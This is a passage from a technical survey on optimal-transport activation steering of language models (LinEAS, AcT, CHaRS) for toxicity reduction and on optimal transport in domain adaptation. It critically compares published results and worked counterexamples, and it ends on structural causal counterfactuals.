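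Researchers have also applied transport-based steering to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* fits an affine map that matches means and second moments. Across three such models, it reports gains in instruction-following accuracy, including gains of 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Attributing such a gain to transport would require comparing the affine map with a plain shift, which is a special case of it.

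### Training all layers together

Fitting one layer after another can't correct an early edit that turns out to have bad effects later in the network. LinEAS, the later method of Rodríguez and colleagues, keeps a line for each coordinate but trains the lines at all layers at once. Its training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} W_2^2\big(A_{\ell j},\, B_{\ell j}\big) + \gamma R,$$

where $A_{\ell j}$ contains the edited source values of coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$, and $B_{\ell j}$ contains the target values. The distance $W_2^2$ is the average squared difference between the two sorted lists. The penalty $R$ is optional, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

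The transport distance in this loss measures how far the edited values still are from the target, not how far the edit has moved them, so without the penalty the loss does not limit the total movement. At any one layer, lines with positive slopes still move the values no farther than necessary to produce the resulting distribution, but many combinations of edits across layers could make the loss equally small.

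The main toxicity experiment used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and no penalty. The baseline in the last two columns adds a difference of means at strength 1, at either the middle layer or all layers.

| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Difference of means, middle layer | Difference of means, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.00% | 1.60% | 0.73% | 4.93% | 0.80% |
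| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.50% | 1.07% | 2.86% | 1.15% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% | 4.72% | 0.07% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.25% | 1.88% | 4.00% | 1.20% |

LinEAS clearly outperforms Linear-AcT only in Gemma, where the two methods edited the model in different places. The researchers chose the kind of layer that worked best for each method, so LinEAS acted after the normalisation layers and Linear-AcT inside the attention layers. This gave LinEAS twice as many parameters. In the other three models, the two methods had the same number of parameters and their results differed less.

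The experiment provides little evidence about plain steering. At strength 1, steering with the difference of means hardly changed toxicity when applied at the middle layer. Applied at all layers, it cut Gemma's MMLU accuracy from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That strength was therefore too weak in the first setting and far too strong in the second, and the researchers tried no intermediate strengths. Mean-AcT, which fits its shifts in order and had matched Linear-AcT in the earlier study, would have been a fairer baseline.

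Joint training had a larger effect when the researchers combined two edits. They trained separate maps for concepts such as "night" and "elephant", then applied one map after the other in Gemma. Linear-AcT's maps produced their own concept 82% of the time when used alone, but combining two produced both concepts in 1.3% of sentences. LinEAS produced both in about 16% of sentences without a penalty and 19% with one. Prompting the model to mention both worked in 17%. An optimal map is defined for one source distribution, so it has no guarantee for states that another map has already moved.

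### Minimal as few changed coordinates

The penalty in LinEAS makes edits minimal in another sense, by favoring changes to fewer coordinates. One term sums the absolute values of $\omega - 1$ and $\beta$ over all coordinates. This pushes many coordinates to exactly $\omega = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which leaves them unchanged. A second term groups the parameters by layer and can leave whole layers unedited.

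Minimizing squared displacement doesn't favour edits that change few coordinates. Shifting one coordinate by 3 and shifting nine coordinates by 1 each both give a squared displacement of 9, but the penalty is 3 for the first edit and 9 for the second. The penalty also doesn't directly measure how far states move. If a coordinate has values near 100, multiplying it by 0.9 moves each state by about 10 but adds only 0.1 to the penalty, whereas subtracting 10 adds 10.

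In Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues restricted the edit to about 1% of the coordinates and kept most of the reduction in toxicity. Compared with editing all coordinates, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia and raised MMLU accuracy. This is one of the few comparisons of side effects between edits that are roughly equally effective, and it suggests that changing fewer coordinates does less harm. But leaving 99% of the coordinates unchanged probably also reduces displacement, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of coordinates matters more than displacement.

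### The effect of better examples

*Steering by Influence* describes independent runs of AcT and LinEAS at the University of Oxford. For toxicity, the researchers also gave more weight to the toxic comments most relevant to the concept, without changing the form of the map. A language model classified each continuation as toxic or non-toxic.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic | MMLU |
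|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted examples | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |

Joint training helped in Llama but not in Gemma. Weighting the examples improved LinEAS in both models at the same MMLU accuracy, although Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 32.4 to 34.6. Choosing examples better can thus matter at least as much as fitting the map better. With AcT, the same weights lowered toxicity further, but Llama's MMLU accuracy fell to 27.6%.

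The Oxford runs also reproduced AcT's gain on TruthfulQA in Gemma, where the share of correct answers rose from 20.9% to 25.6% with 1,024 pairs of examples. LinEAS reached only 21.4%. The researchers did not test plain steering, and they leave comparisons at matched capability to future work.

### A vector for each cluster

AcT and LinEAS treat each class as a single cloud, even though toxic comments include insults, threats and slurs that may occupy different regions. Abdullaev and colleagues designed Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS) to account for such differences within a class. It divides the toxic and non-toxic states into clusters, computes an entropic coupling between the cluster centres, and gives each toxic cluster a vector from its centre to the average of the non-toxic centres coupled to it. To edit a new state, CHaRS combines these vectors, giving nearby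 clusters more weight. Abdullaev and colleagues assume that matched clusters differ only by a shift, and allowing each cluster its own variance in each coordinate didn't improve their results.

They compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, fitting both methods layer by layer:

| Model | Toxic: none | Linear-AcT | CHaRS | Wikipedia perplexity: none | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
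|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 14.40 | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 9.17 | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 10.13 | 10.36 | 10.61 |

CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT in all three models, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia two to four and a half times as much. Its MMLU accuracy was also lower, by 1.1 percentage points in Gemma and about 0.2 in the other models. Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that CHaRS doesn't degrade the model relative to Linear-AcT. The perplexity of the generated text was about the same for both methods, which supports their conclusion, but the Wikipedia figures don't. CHaRS may have removed more toxicity partly because it steered more strongly, and the experiment didn't compare the methods at equal toxicity. It also had no difference-of-means baseline, so it couldn't show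 whether the clusters and the coupling improved on a single vector.

Abdullaev and colleagues asked 44 people to choose between pictures made with CHaRS and Linear-AcT. When judging style, people chose the CHaRS picture 54% of the time for "cyberpunk" and 79% for "sketch". When judging which picture matched the caption better, they chose it 60% and 63% of the time, respectively. Because people judged style and content separately, this is better evidence that the methods differ in more than strength, though the study again compared CHaRS only with Linear-AcT.

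### Why the coupling can drop out

The proof of Makarov's identity, mentioned earlier, helps to show when a clustered map can differ from plain steering at all. Let $p_i$ be the share of toxic states in source cluster $i$ and $\mu_i$ its centre. Let $q_j$ and $\nu_j$ be the share and centre of target cluster $j$. A coupling sends weight $\pi_{ij}$ from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$, and cluster $i$ moves by

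$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j \pi_{ij}\nu_j - \mu_i.$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ and adding up the clusters gives

$$\sum_i p_i D_i = \sum_j\Big(\sum_i \pi_{ij}\Big)\nu_j - \sum_i p_i\mu_i = \sum_j q_j\nu_j - m_S = m_T - m_S = \Delta.$$

The proof uses two facts, neither of which depends on the cost of the coupling. Every coupling gives each target cluster the correct total weight $q_j$, and the average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, is the class mean.

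A token $x$ receives the push $d(x) = \sum_i w_i(x) D_i$, where the routing weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1. Subtracting the identity from this formula gives

$$d(x) - \Delta = \sum_i \big(w_i(x) - p_i\big) D_i.$$

The coupling therefore affects a token only to the extent that its routing weights differ from the cluster sizes. Suppose two equally large toxic clusters are centred at 0 and 4, and two equally large non-toxic clusters are centred at 6 and 12. The difference of means is 7.

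| Coupling | Move of cluster at 0 | Move of cluster at 4 | Push with weights 50% and 50% | Push with weights 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Independent | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Reversed | 12 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

With equal weights, even the worst coupling turns into plain steering. With unequal weights, the choice of coupling matters a great deal.

In the released CHaRS code, the default settings for toxicity keep the weights nearly proportional to the cluster sizes. The code multiplies each cluster's size by $e^{-s_i/h}$, where $s_i$ is the squared distance from the token to the cluster's centre and $h$ is the median of these distances. It fits four clusters to averages over whole texts. These averages lie close together and far from most single tokens, so most tokens are almost equally far from all four centres. If the squared distances are 100, 105, 110 and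 115, and the code takes 105 as the median, the largest factor is only 1.15 times the smallest. Makarov measured this ratio at between 1.11 and 1.29 for typical tokens in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. On average, the resulting push differed from the difference of means by 0.7 to 2.7% of its length.

### CHaRS against the difference of means

A small difference between vectors could still change the text, so Makarov also compared the models' outputs. The main experiment used the released code to steer every layer with CHaRS and with Mean-AcT. Both models continued 3,000 toxic prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The continuations were rated with the toxic-bert classifier, and their perplexity was measured with a separate language model.

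Before the run, Makarov decided to count the methods as equivalent if the 90% interval for their relative difference lay within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. There were eight tests, covering two models, two strengths and two measures. The table gives CHaRS's score relative to Mean-AcT's, with the interval in brackets.

| Model | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
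| Gemma | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite | 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite | 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

All eight tests found equivalence. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference, because the intervals rule out effects beyond the margins. CHaRS had left 21% less toxicity than Linear-AcT in the Gemma experiment of Abdullaev and colleagues, but Makarov also found no such advantage. The results of all three methods nearly coincided on a plot of fluency against toxicity.

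When Makarov steered only one layer at strength 2, the default CHaRS map and the difference of means produced identical continuations for 54% of prompts in Gemma and 46% in Granite. This equivalence depends on fitting the map to averages over texts. When the default map was fitted to last tokens instead, it left 34% less toxicity than the matching difference of means in Granite at strength 3. Makarov fitted each method only once in the every-layer experiment and didn't test the larger Llama and Qwen models, where CHaRS had shown its largest gains.

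### Clusters of single tokens

The identity suggests how to build a clustered map that does differ from plain steering. Makarov's map with 32 clusters of single tokens, described earlier, differs because its routing weights fall off much faster with distance. Makarov used it to steer one layer and compared it with a difference of means fitted to the same tokens at that layer, so neither the fitting data nor the choice of layer can explain the results.

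At strength 3, the difference of means lowered the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.025 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite. The token-level map lowered it further, to 37–39% below the difference of means in Gemma and 51–61% below it in Granite, depending on the random start of the clustering. In the main run, 50 of 3,000 Gemma continuations scored at least 0.5 with the difference of means, compared with 26 with the token-level map. In Granite, the counts were 128 and 30. At strength 1, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

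Makarov also compared side effects at equal toxicity. The difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite to bring toxicity down to the level the token-level map reached at strength 3. At those strengths, it produced less fluent text than the token-level map. The table includes a nearly constant map, which Makarov built from the same clusters and coupling but gives every token almost the same push.

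| Map | Strength | Gemma: toxicity | Perplexity at equal toxicity | Granite: toxicity | Perplexity at equal toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 2 | −16% | −3.4% | −29% | −7.2% |
| Token-level | 3 | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant | 2 | −22% | −1.8% | −14% | −2.2% |
| Nearly constant | 3 | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

All figures are relative to the difference of means. On non-toxic prompts, the token-level map also raised perplexity less than a difference of means that removed as much toxicity. These comparisons cover fluency, not knowledge or reasoning. Makarov chose the maps partly from pilot runs on the same prompts.

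The advantage is less certain in Gemma than in Granite. Makarov fitted the maps to Jigsaw comments, and toxic-bert was trained on similar comments, so the maps may remove exactly what this classifier detects. In Granite, two classifiers trained on other data also showed the advantage at strengths 2 and 3. In Gemma, a classifier for offensive language showed it only at strength 3, and a classifier for implicit hate speech showed no significant advantage at either strength.

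It is harder to credit the token-level map's success to treating tokens differently, because the nearly constant map, which is practically a single vector, left 14 to 30% less toxicity than the difference of means. The two can differ because the map weights all 32 clusters equally rather than by size. Many of the largest clusters contain function words such as "the" and "of", while the clusters that move furthest contain profanity and slurs. Equal weights probably make those small clusters count for more, much as the Oxford researchers gave more weight to influential toxic comments. The nearly constant map also pushed 4 to 10% further along the difference of means, so part of its gain comes from a stronger push. At equal toxicity, it was significantly more fluent than plain steering only in Granite at strength 3.

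Comparing the two clustered maps gives mixed results. In Granite, the token-level map left clearly less toxicity than the nearly constant one at strengths 2 and 3. In Gemma it didn't, although at strength 3 its output was more fluent and equally toxic. The maps differ both in how sharply they route tokens and in whether they account for cluster size, so Granite's result doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

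Makarov didn't test whether the optimal coupling is necessary. One test would keep the clusters and the routing but send each toxic cluster to its nearest non-toxic cluster, without requiring the totals to match the target distribution. If that worked equally well, the edit wouldn't need premise 1. A random coupling between clusters of the same sizes would test premise 2, because it matches the totals without keeping movement small. Adding the token-level map's average shift to every token would show how much of the gain a better single vector can provide.

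## The record in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation tests premise 2 more directly than steering does, because every point belongs to a class, such as a digit or a type of land use. A good matching should at least send each point to its own class, so researchers can hide the class labels in one domain, fit a map, and count the points it sends to the wrong class.

### Moving labelled data onto unlabelled data

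Suppose a developer has satellite images of one city, labelled with roads, fields and buildings, and needs a classifier for another city whose images have no labels. Differences in light and atmosphere change the pixel values, so a classifier trained on the first city may fail on the second. The labelled city is the source domain and the unlabelled one is the target domain.

Nicolas Courty, Rémi Flamary, Devis Tuia and Alain Rakotomamonjy present a transport method for this task in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*. A program computes the optimal coupling between the source and target points, then moves each source point to the average of the target points coupled to it. Each moved point keeps its label, and the developer trains a new classifier on the moved points.

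The method assumes that some transformation $T$ turned the source data into the target data without changing the labels:

$$P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid T(x)).$$

If 30% of the source images at $x$ show a road, then 30% of the target images at $T(x)$ must also show one. Many maps match the two distributions, but most break this condition. The method assumes that the map with the least movement satisfies it.

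### Shifts that transport can and cannot recover

*Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* proves that this works for one family of changes. Let the source points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be distinct and equally weighted, and let the target points be $Ax_i + b$, where $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. With squared Euclidean cost, the optimal matching then pairs every $x_i$ with its own image. A short calculation shows why. If $x_i$ instead receives the image of $x_{\sigma(i)}$, for some reordering $\sigma$, the total cost rises by exactly

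$$\sum_i (x_i - x_{\sigma(i)})^\top A\,(x_i - x_{\sigma(i)}),$$

which is positive unless every point keeps its own partner. The size of the change doesn't matter here. A shift by 1,000 or a tenfold stretch is as easy to recover as a tiny one, provided that the samples contain every point and its image.

A rotation matrix isn't symmetric unless the rotation is a half turn, in which case its eigenvalues are negative. Suppose two points of class A are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and two of class B are at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Rotating all four by 90 degrees gives target points in the same four places, with the classes exchanged. The optimal matching leaves every point where it is, so it assigns the wrong label to every target point.

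Courty and his coauthors tested rotations on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The table gives the share of target points the final classifier got wrong. The last column shows the results with an added penalty, explained below, that uses the source labels.

| Rotation | No adaptation | Exact transport | Transport with class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0% | 0% | 0% |
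| 30° | 24.0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 40° | 31.2% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| 50° | 40.0% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| 70° | 76.4% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| 90° | 82.8% | 50.7% | 50.8% |

A small rotation moves the points only a short distance relative to the gap between the crescents, so few of them end up in the wrong class. At 90 degrees, transport does no better than guessing. Rotating the crescents the other way and swapping their labels would produce almost the same target points, so the unlabelled data don't show which rotation took place.

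Optimal transport does just as badly when the classes appear in reverse order in the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes a source that is uniform between −1 and 0, with positive labels above −0.5, and a target that is uniform between 1 and 2, with positive labels below 1.5. The optimal map adds 2 to every point and reverses every label. The reflection $x \mapsto 1 - x$ would preserve every label, but its average squared displacement is 4.33 instead of 4.

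### When class proportions change

Transport can also fail when the points barely move. Suppose half of the source is class A, in a narrow cluster around 0, and half is class B, in a narrow cluster around 10. In the target, both clusters have moved up by 1, but 90% of the points belong to class A and 10% to class B.

Class B makes up 50% of the source weight, but its cluster in the target has room for only 10%. The other 40% must go to class A's cluster, so exact transport sends 80% of class B to the wrong class. This is true for any cost function because the distributions must match.

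The sorted matching fills the lower five ninths of class A's target cluster with points labelled A and the upper four ninths with points labelled B. A flexible classifier trained on these points would mislabel 40% of the target. Without adaptation, a classifier with its threshold at 5 would make no mistakes.

The same numbers could describe hidden states in the earlier case of comments about politics and cooking. The coordinate would be the topic, with cooking near 0 and politics near 10, and making a comment non-toxic would add 1. Half of the toxic comments would be about politics, but only 10% of the non-toxic comments would be. Any edit that satisfies premise 1, including the one with the smallest movement, must then turn at least 80% of the toxic political comments into comments about cooking.

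Weaker requirements cause smaller errors in this example. The toxic mean is 5 and the non-toxic mean is 2, so plain steering subtracts 3. This moves the political comments from 10 to 7, which is still closer to non-toxic politics at 11 than to cooking at 1. MiMiC, which also matches the covariance, moves them to 5, which is closer to cooking. Even plain steering moves the states in the wrong direction, because the difference in topic between the two sets outweighs the difference in tone. If a researcher balanced the topics in the two sets before fitting, all three methods would add 1.

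### Repairs and what they give up

**Class penalties.** The penalty in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* discourages couplings that send source points of different classes to the same target point:

$$\Omega(\pi) = \sum_j \sum_c \big\|\pi_{c,j}\big\|_2,$$

where $\pi_{c,j}$ lists the weights that target point $j$ receives from the source points of class $c$. If a target point receives 0.5 from each of two source points, it adds 0.71 to the penalty when they share a class and 1 when they don't. The coupling still matches both samples exactly, but it no longer has the least cost, so the method keeps premise 1 and gives up premise 2.

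The class penalty doesn't solve the problem of changed proportions. In the example, every target point can receive weight from a single class while 80% of class B still lands in class A's cluster. Courty and his coauthors acknowledge that the method needs equal class proportions in both domains, though they say it still works when the differences are small.

**Joint transport.** Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, match points and labels together. Since the target has no labels, they use the predictions of the classifier $f$ that they are training. Matching source point $x$, with label $y$, to target point $x'$ costs

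$$\alpha\,d(x,x') + L\big(y, f(x')\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance, $L$ is the loss for a wrong prediction and $\alpha$ balances the two. The program alternates between improving the coupling and improving the classifier. The result is a classifier for the target and not a rule for moving points, so a steering method couldn't use it directly as an edit. It also still matches all the weight on both sides. In the example, its objective is lower for a classifier that mislabels 40% of the target than for one that makes no mistakes, unless a penalty on complicated classifiers outweighs the difference.

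**Reweighting.** In *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift* (2018), Redko, Flamary and colleagues estimate the target's class proportions and the coupling together by finding the source proportions that minimize the transport distance. They prove that this finds the true proportions if each class has the same distribution in both domains and no class is a mixture of the others. In the example, the distance is smallest at the correct 90%, even though both clusters have moved by 1. If they had moved by 6, minimizing the distance would put all the weight on class B, because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is.

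For an edit, reweighting means fitting the map to a rebalanced source. Applying that map to the original source puts half of the edited points near 11, where the target has only 10% of its points. The points keep their classes because the edited distribution doesn't match the target.

Partial transport moves only a chosen share of the weight, while unbalanced transport penalizes mismatched totals. Suppose the objective adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of weight left unmatched on either side. Leaving two points unmatched is then better than matching them if the transport cost between them exceeds $2\lambda$. In the example, that cost is about 1 within a class and about 81 from class B to class A's cluster, so any $\lambda$ from roughly 0.5 to 40.5 keeps all the matched points in their own class.

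The remaining 80% of class B is then unmatched. A steering method could give these states the displacement of their matched neighbours, which preserves the topic but again gives up premise 1. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) concerns an extreme case in which a class occurs in only one domain. It cites studies that apply partial and unbalanced transport to small batches of data.

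If weight can go unmatched, transport also no longer recovers large shifts. Suppose both domains are half class A and half class B, and both clusters move up by 6, A from 0 to 6 and B from 10 to 16. Full transport matches each class to its own new cluster. With $\lambda = 10$, unbalanced transport sends all of class B to class A's new cluster at 6 and leaves class A unmatched. Unbalanced transport works only if the shift is small compared with the gap between the classes.

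### Bounds on the error

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, bound the error of a classifier $h$ on the target. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T) + \lambda_{\text{joint}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors on the source and target domains, and $W_1$ is the transport distance when the cost is a distance rather than its square. The last term is the smallest total error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. The proof requires a suitably bounded loss and a distance based on a kernel.

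Transport reduces the distance term, but it can increase the joint error, which a developer can't measure without target labels. Redko and his coauthors warn that transport may send a positive and a negative point to the same place, or positive points to negative ones. They conclude that it isn't reasonable in practice to assume transport preserves labels.

The example with changed proportions shows how large the increase can be. Before transport, a threshold at 5 classifies both domains perfectly, so the joint error is zero. After an exact match, any classifier must assign class B to the same share $q$ of both domains. The true shares are 50% and 10%, so the two errors add up to at least

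$$|0.5 - q| + |q - 0.1| \ge 0.4.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which also applies when the match is imperfect:

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2.$$

The distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the points after alignment, and the bound holds when the labels differ at least as much as the aligned points do. It also covers methods that move only the source. When the match in the example is exact, the bound puts the total error at 7% or more, far below the true minimum of 40%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the bound that aligning the domains while minimising the source error is "fundamentally flawed when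 label distributions differ".

Equal class proportions make this lower bound zero, but they don't make alignment safe, as the example with reversed labels between 1 and 2 showed. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give another counterexample in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and the target fills the other two. Points in the upper half are labelled positive, and the rest negative. Keeping only the horizontal or only the vertical coordinate gives the two domains identical distributions and allows a perfect classifier on the source. On the target, the classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is always right and the one that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong, but the available data give no way to tell which is which.

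Optimal transport gets half of the labels wrong in this square. The square has a diagonal symmetry that leaves the source's upper left quarter in place and exchanges the two target quarters. Since the optimal map is unique, it must have the same symmetry, so it sends half of that quarter's points right, to the correct label, and half down, to the wrong one.

Johansson and colleagues also tested alignment when it wasn't needed. They used handwritten digits in both domains and removed more and more digits from the target, while the source still covered everything in the target. They compared a classifier trained on the source with DANN, a method that trains a network until a second network can't identify from the hidden states which domain an image came from. DANN's error rose steadily as they removed digits. Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on three sets of digit images and found that its accuracy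 on the target peaked within ten iterations and then declined, although its accuracy on the source kept improving. DANN doesn't use optimal transport, but it is also designed to match the distributions of the two domains.

### Early image experiments

The first large tests of transport, in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, were encouraging. They covered handwritten digits from two collections, faces in four poses and everyday objects from four image sources. The table gives average accuracy on the target for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point.

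| Images | No adaptation | Exact transport | Entropic transport | Transport with class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 48.7% | 50.0% | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Faces | 26.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| Objects | 28.5% | 36.7% | 42.3% | 47.7% |

The exact coupling has the lowest transport cost, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the three transport methods on each kind of image. On one of the two tasks with digit images, its accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 58.3% without adaptation. Much of the gain therefore came from smoothing the matching and using class labels, not from minimising movement.

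Courty and his coauthors also transported activations from a neural network trained to recognise objects, which closely resembles editing hidden states. With 4,096-coordinate vectors from the network's sixth layer, average accuracy on the object images was 65.2% without adaptation, 83.6% with entropic transport and 88.2% with the class penalty. But the experiment didn't test whether a network could continue computing from the moved activations, because the aim was to label new images.

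A few target labels helped considerably. In another test on the object images, the researchers had three labelled target images per class. With the class penalty, accuracy was 46.6% when they used these images only to train the final classifier. It rose to 55.6% when they also prevented the coupling from matching these images to source images of other classes.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using labelled target images, which a developer who needs unsupervised adaptation does not have.

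### Benchmarks with realistic model selection

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 adaptation methods, choosing each method's settings without target labels. One way to do this is to adapt from source to target, predict the target labels, adapt back, and check how many of the original source labels are recovered. The study did use target accuracy to choose the best such check for each method, so the results still benefit slightly from target labels.

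They simulated several kinds of change in two dimensions. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Method | Class proportions change | Positions of the classes change | Target is a mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 85% | 66% | 19% |
| Exact transport | 57% | 82% | 2% |
| Transport with class penalty | 58% | 81% | 11% |
| Joint transport | 58% | 82% | 13% |
| Linear transport | 73% | 76% | 18% |
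| Training on target labels | 93% | 82% | 98% |

Exact transport did as well as training on target labels when the classes changed position, but it did serious harm when their proportions changed. Neither the class penalty nor joint transport fixed this, which is what the worked example would suggest. Methods that only reweight the source points kept 83 to 86% accuracy. Transport failed on the mirror image because a reflection has a negative eigenvalue.

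Linear transport, which uses the same formula as MiMiC, lost less accuracy than exact transport when proportions changed. It also did best on the eight real datasets:

| Data | No adaptation | Exact transport | Class penalty | Linear transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects (Office31) | 65% | 60% | – | 66% |
| Home and office objects (OfficeHome) | 56% | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Digits | 54% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
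| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 76% | 97% | 82% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Mushrooms | 72% | 63% | 82% | 76% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| Brain signals | 55% | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 10.66 | 10.21 | 8.25 | 4.06 |

Exact transport was less accurate than no adaptation on six of the eight datasets. Linear transport was at least as accurate as no adaptation on all eight, to the nearest percentage point. The two text datasets are the most relevant to steering, because the researchers represented each text by a language model's embedding, reduced to 50 coordinates. Transport helped greatly with newsgroup posts but not with Amazon reviews, which Lalou and colleagues attribute to different class proportions in the reviews.

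A linear map is easier to estimate than a general one. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019) prove in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* that the error in estimating a linear map falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples. A linear map also can't split a cluster, as exact transport does when the clusters' proportions change.

Moving the points as little as possible may contribute little to linear transport's success. A method called CORAL also aligns the covariances with a linear map, but it doesn't choose the map that moves the points least. It had the second-best average rank among the adaptation methods, 5.08, and its accuracy was within four percentage points of linear transport's on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, the newsgroup posts, linear transport led by nine percentage points.

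More flexible methods also gained less when their settings were chosen realistically, without target labels. Entropic transport and transport with the class penalty lost up to 10% in accuracy compared with runs that used those labels. A version of joint transport that also trains a neural network did better. It improved accuracy by four to five percentage points over the same network without adaptation on three image datasets, but made no difference on brain signals. MCC, a method that discourages confusion between classes instead of aligning distributions, had a slightly better average rank.

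The assumption about labels remains in newer work. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) moves the source towards the target in small steps and carries each point's label along unchanged. It acknowledges that this may limit performance when labels shift substantially between domains.

Minimizing movement has thus worked best when the real change is close to a uniform shift or a mild stretch, the classes stay well separated, and their proportions match across the two domains. To check whether their own data meet these conditions, steering researchers could label the topics of the toxic and non-toxic texts, fit the map without those labels, and count how often an edited state's nearest non-toxic neighbours have its original topic. If the count is no higher than for plain steering, the optimal matching has preserved the topic no better.

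## When a transported state is the causal counterfactual

In domain adaptation, a moved point only has to keep its class. Researchers who edit hidden states often want the specific state the model would have had if the concept alone had been different. MiMiC, short for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals, is named for this aim. Whether an optimal map achieves it depends on how the data arose, which can't be inferred from the two sets of points alone.

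### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that say how each variable arises from its causes and from noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. De Lara and Ganassali give an example with two features, the expression of a gene, $X_1$, and a health score, $X_2$. The variable $A$ is 1 if the person smokes and 0 otherwise:

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad A = \mathbf{1}\{X_1 + U_A > 0\}, \qquad X_2 = \alpha X_1 + \beta A + U_2.$$

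Suppose $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = -2$, and a smoker has $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -2$. We can use Judea Pearl's procedure to find what this person's health would have been without smoking. We first compute the noise from the observed values, which gives $U_1 = 1$ and $U_2 = 1$. We then replace the equation for $A$ with $A = 0$, keep the other equations, and solve them with the same noise, which gives $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$.

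Let $g_a$ be the function that produces the features from the noise when $A$ is set to $a$. If each observation has only one possible noise value, the counterfactual map from $a$ to $a'$ is

$$C_{a'\leftarrow a} = g_{a'} \circ g_a^{-1}.$$

In the example, it leaves the gene unchanged and adds $\beta(a'-a)$ to the health score.

Transport between observed smokers and non-smokers gives a different answer, because the gene also makes people more likely to smoke. If $U_1$ and $U_A$ are independent standard normal variables and $U_2$ is independent of both with mean zero, smokers' average gene expression is 1.13 higher than non-smokers', and their average health score is 3.13 lower. Any map that matches the two groups must change people's gene expression, and it puts the average health benefit of not smoking at 3.13 when the true benefit is 2. A trial that assigned smoking at random would remove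 this problem, because gene expression would then have the same distribution in both groups.

### Lewis's most similar world

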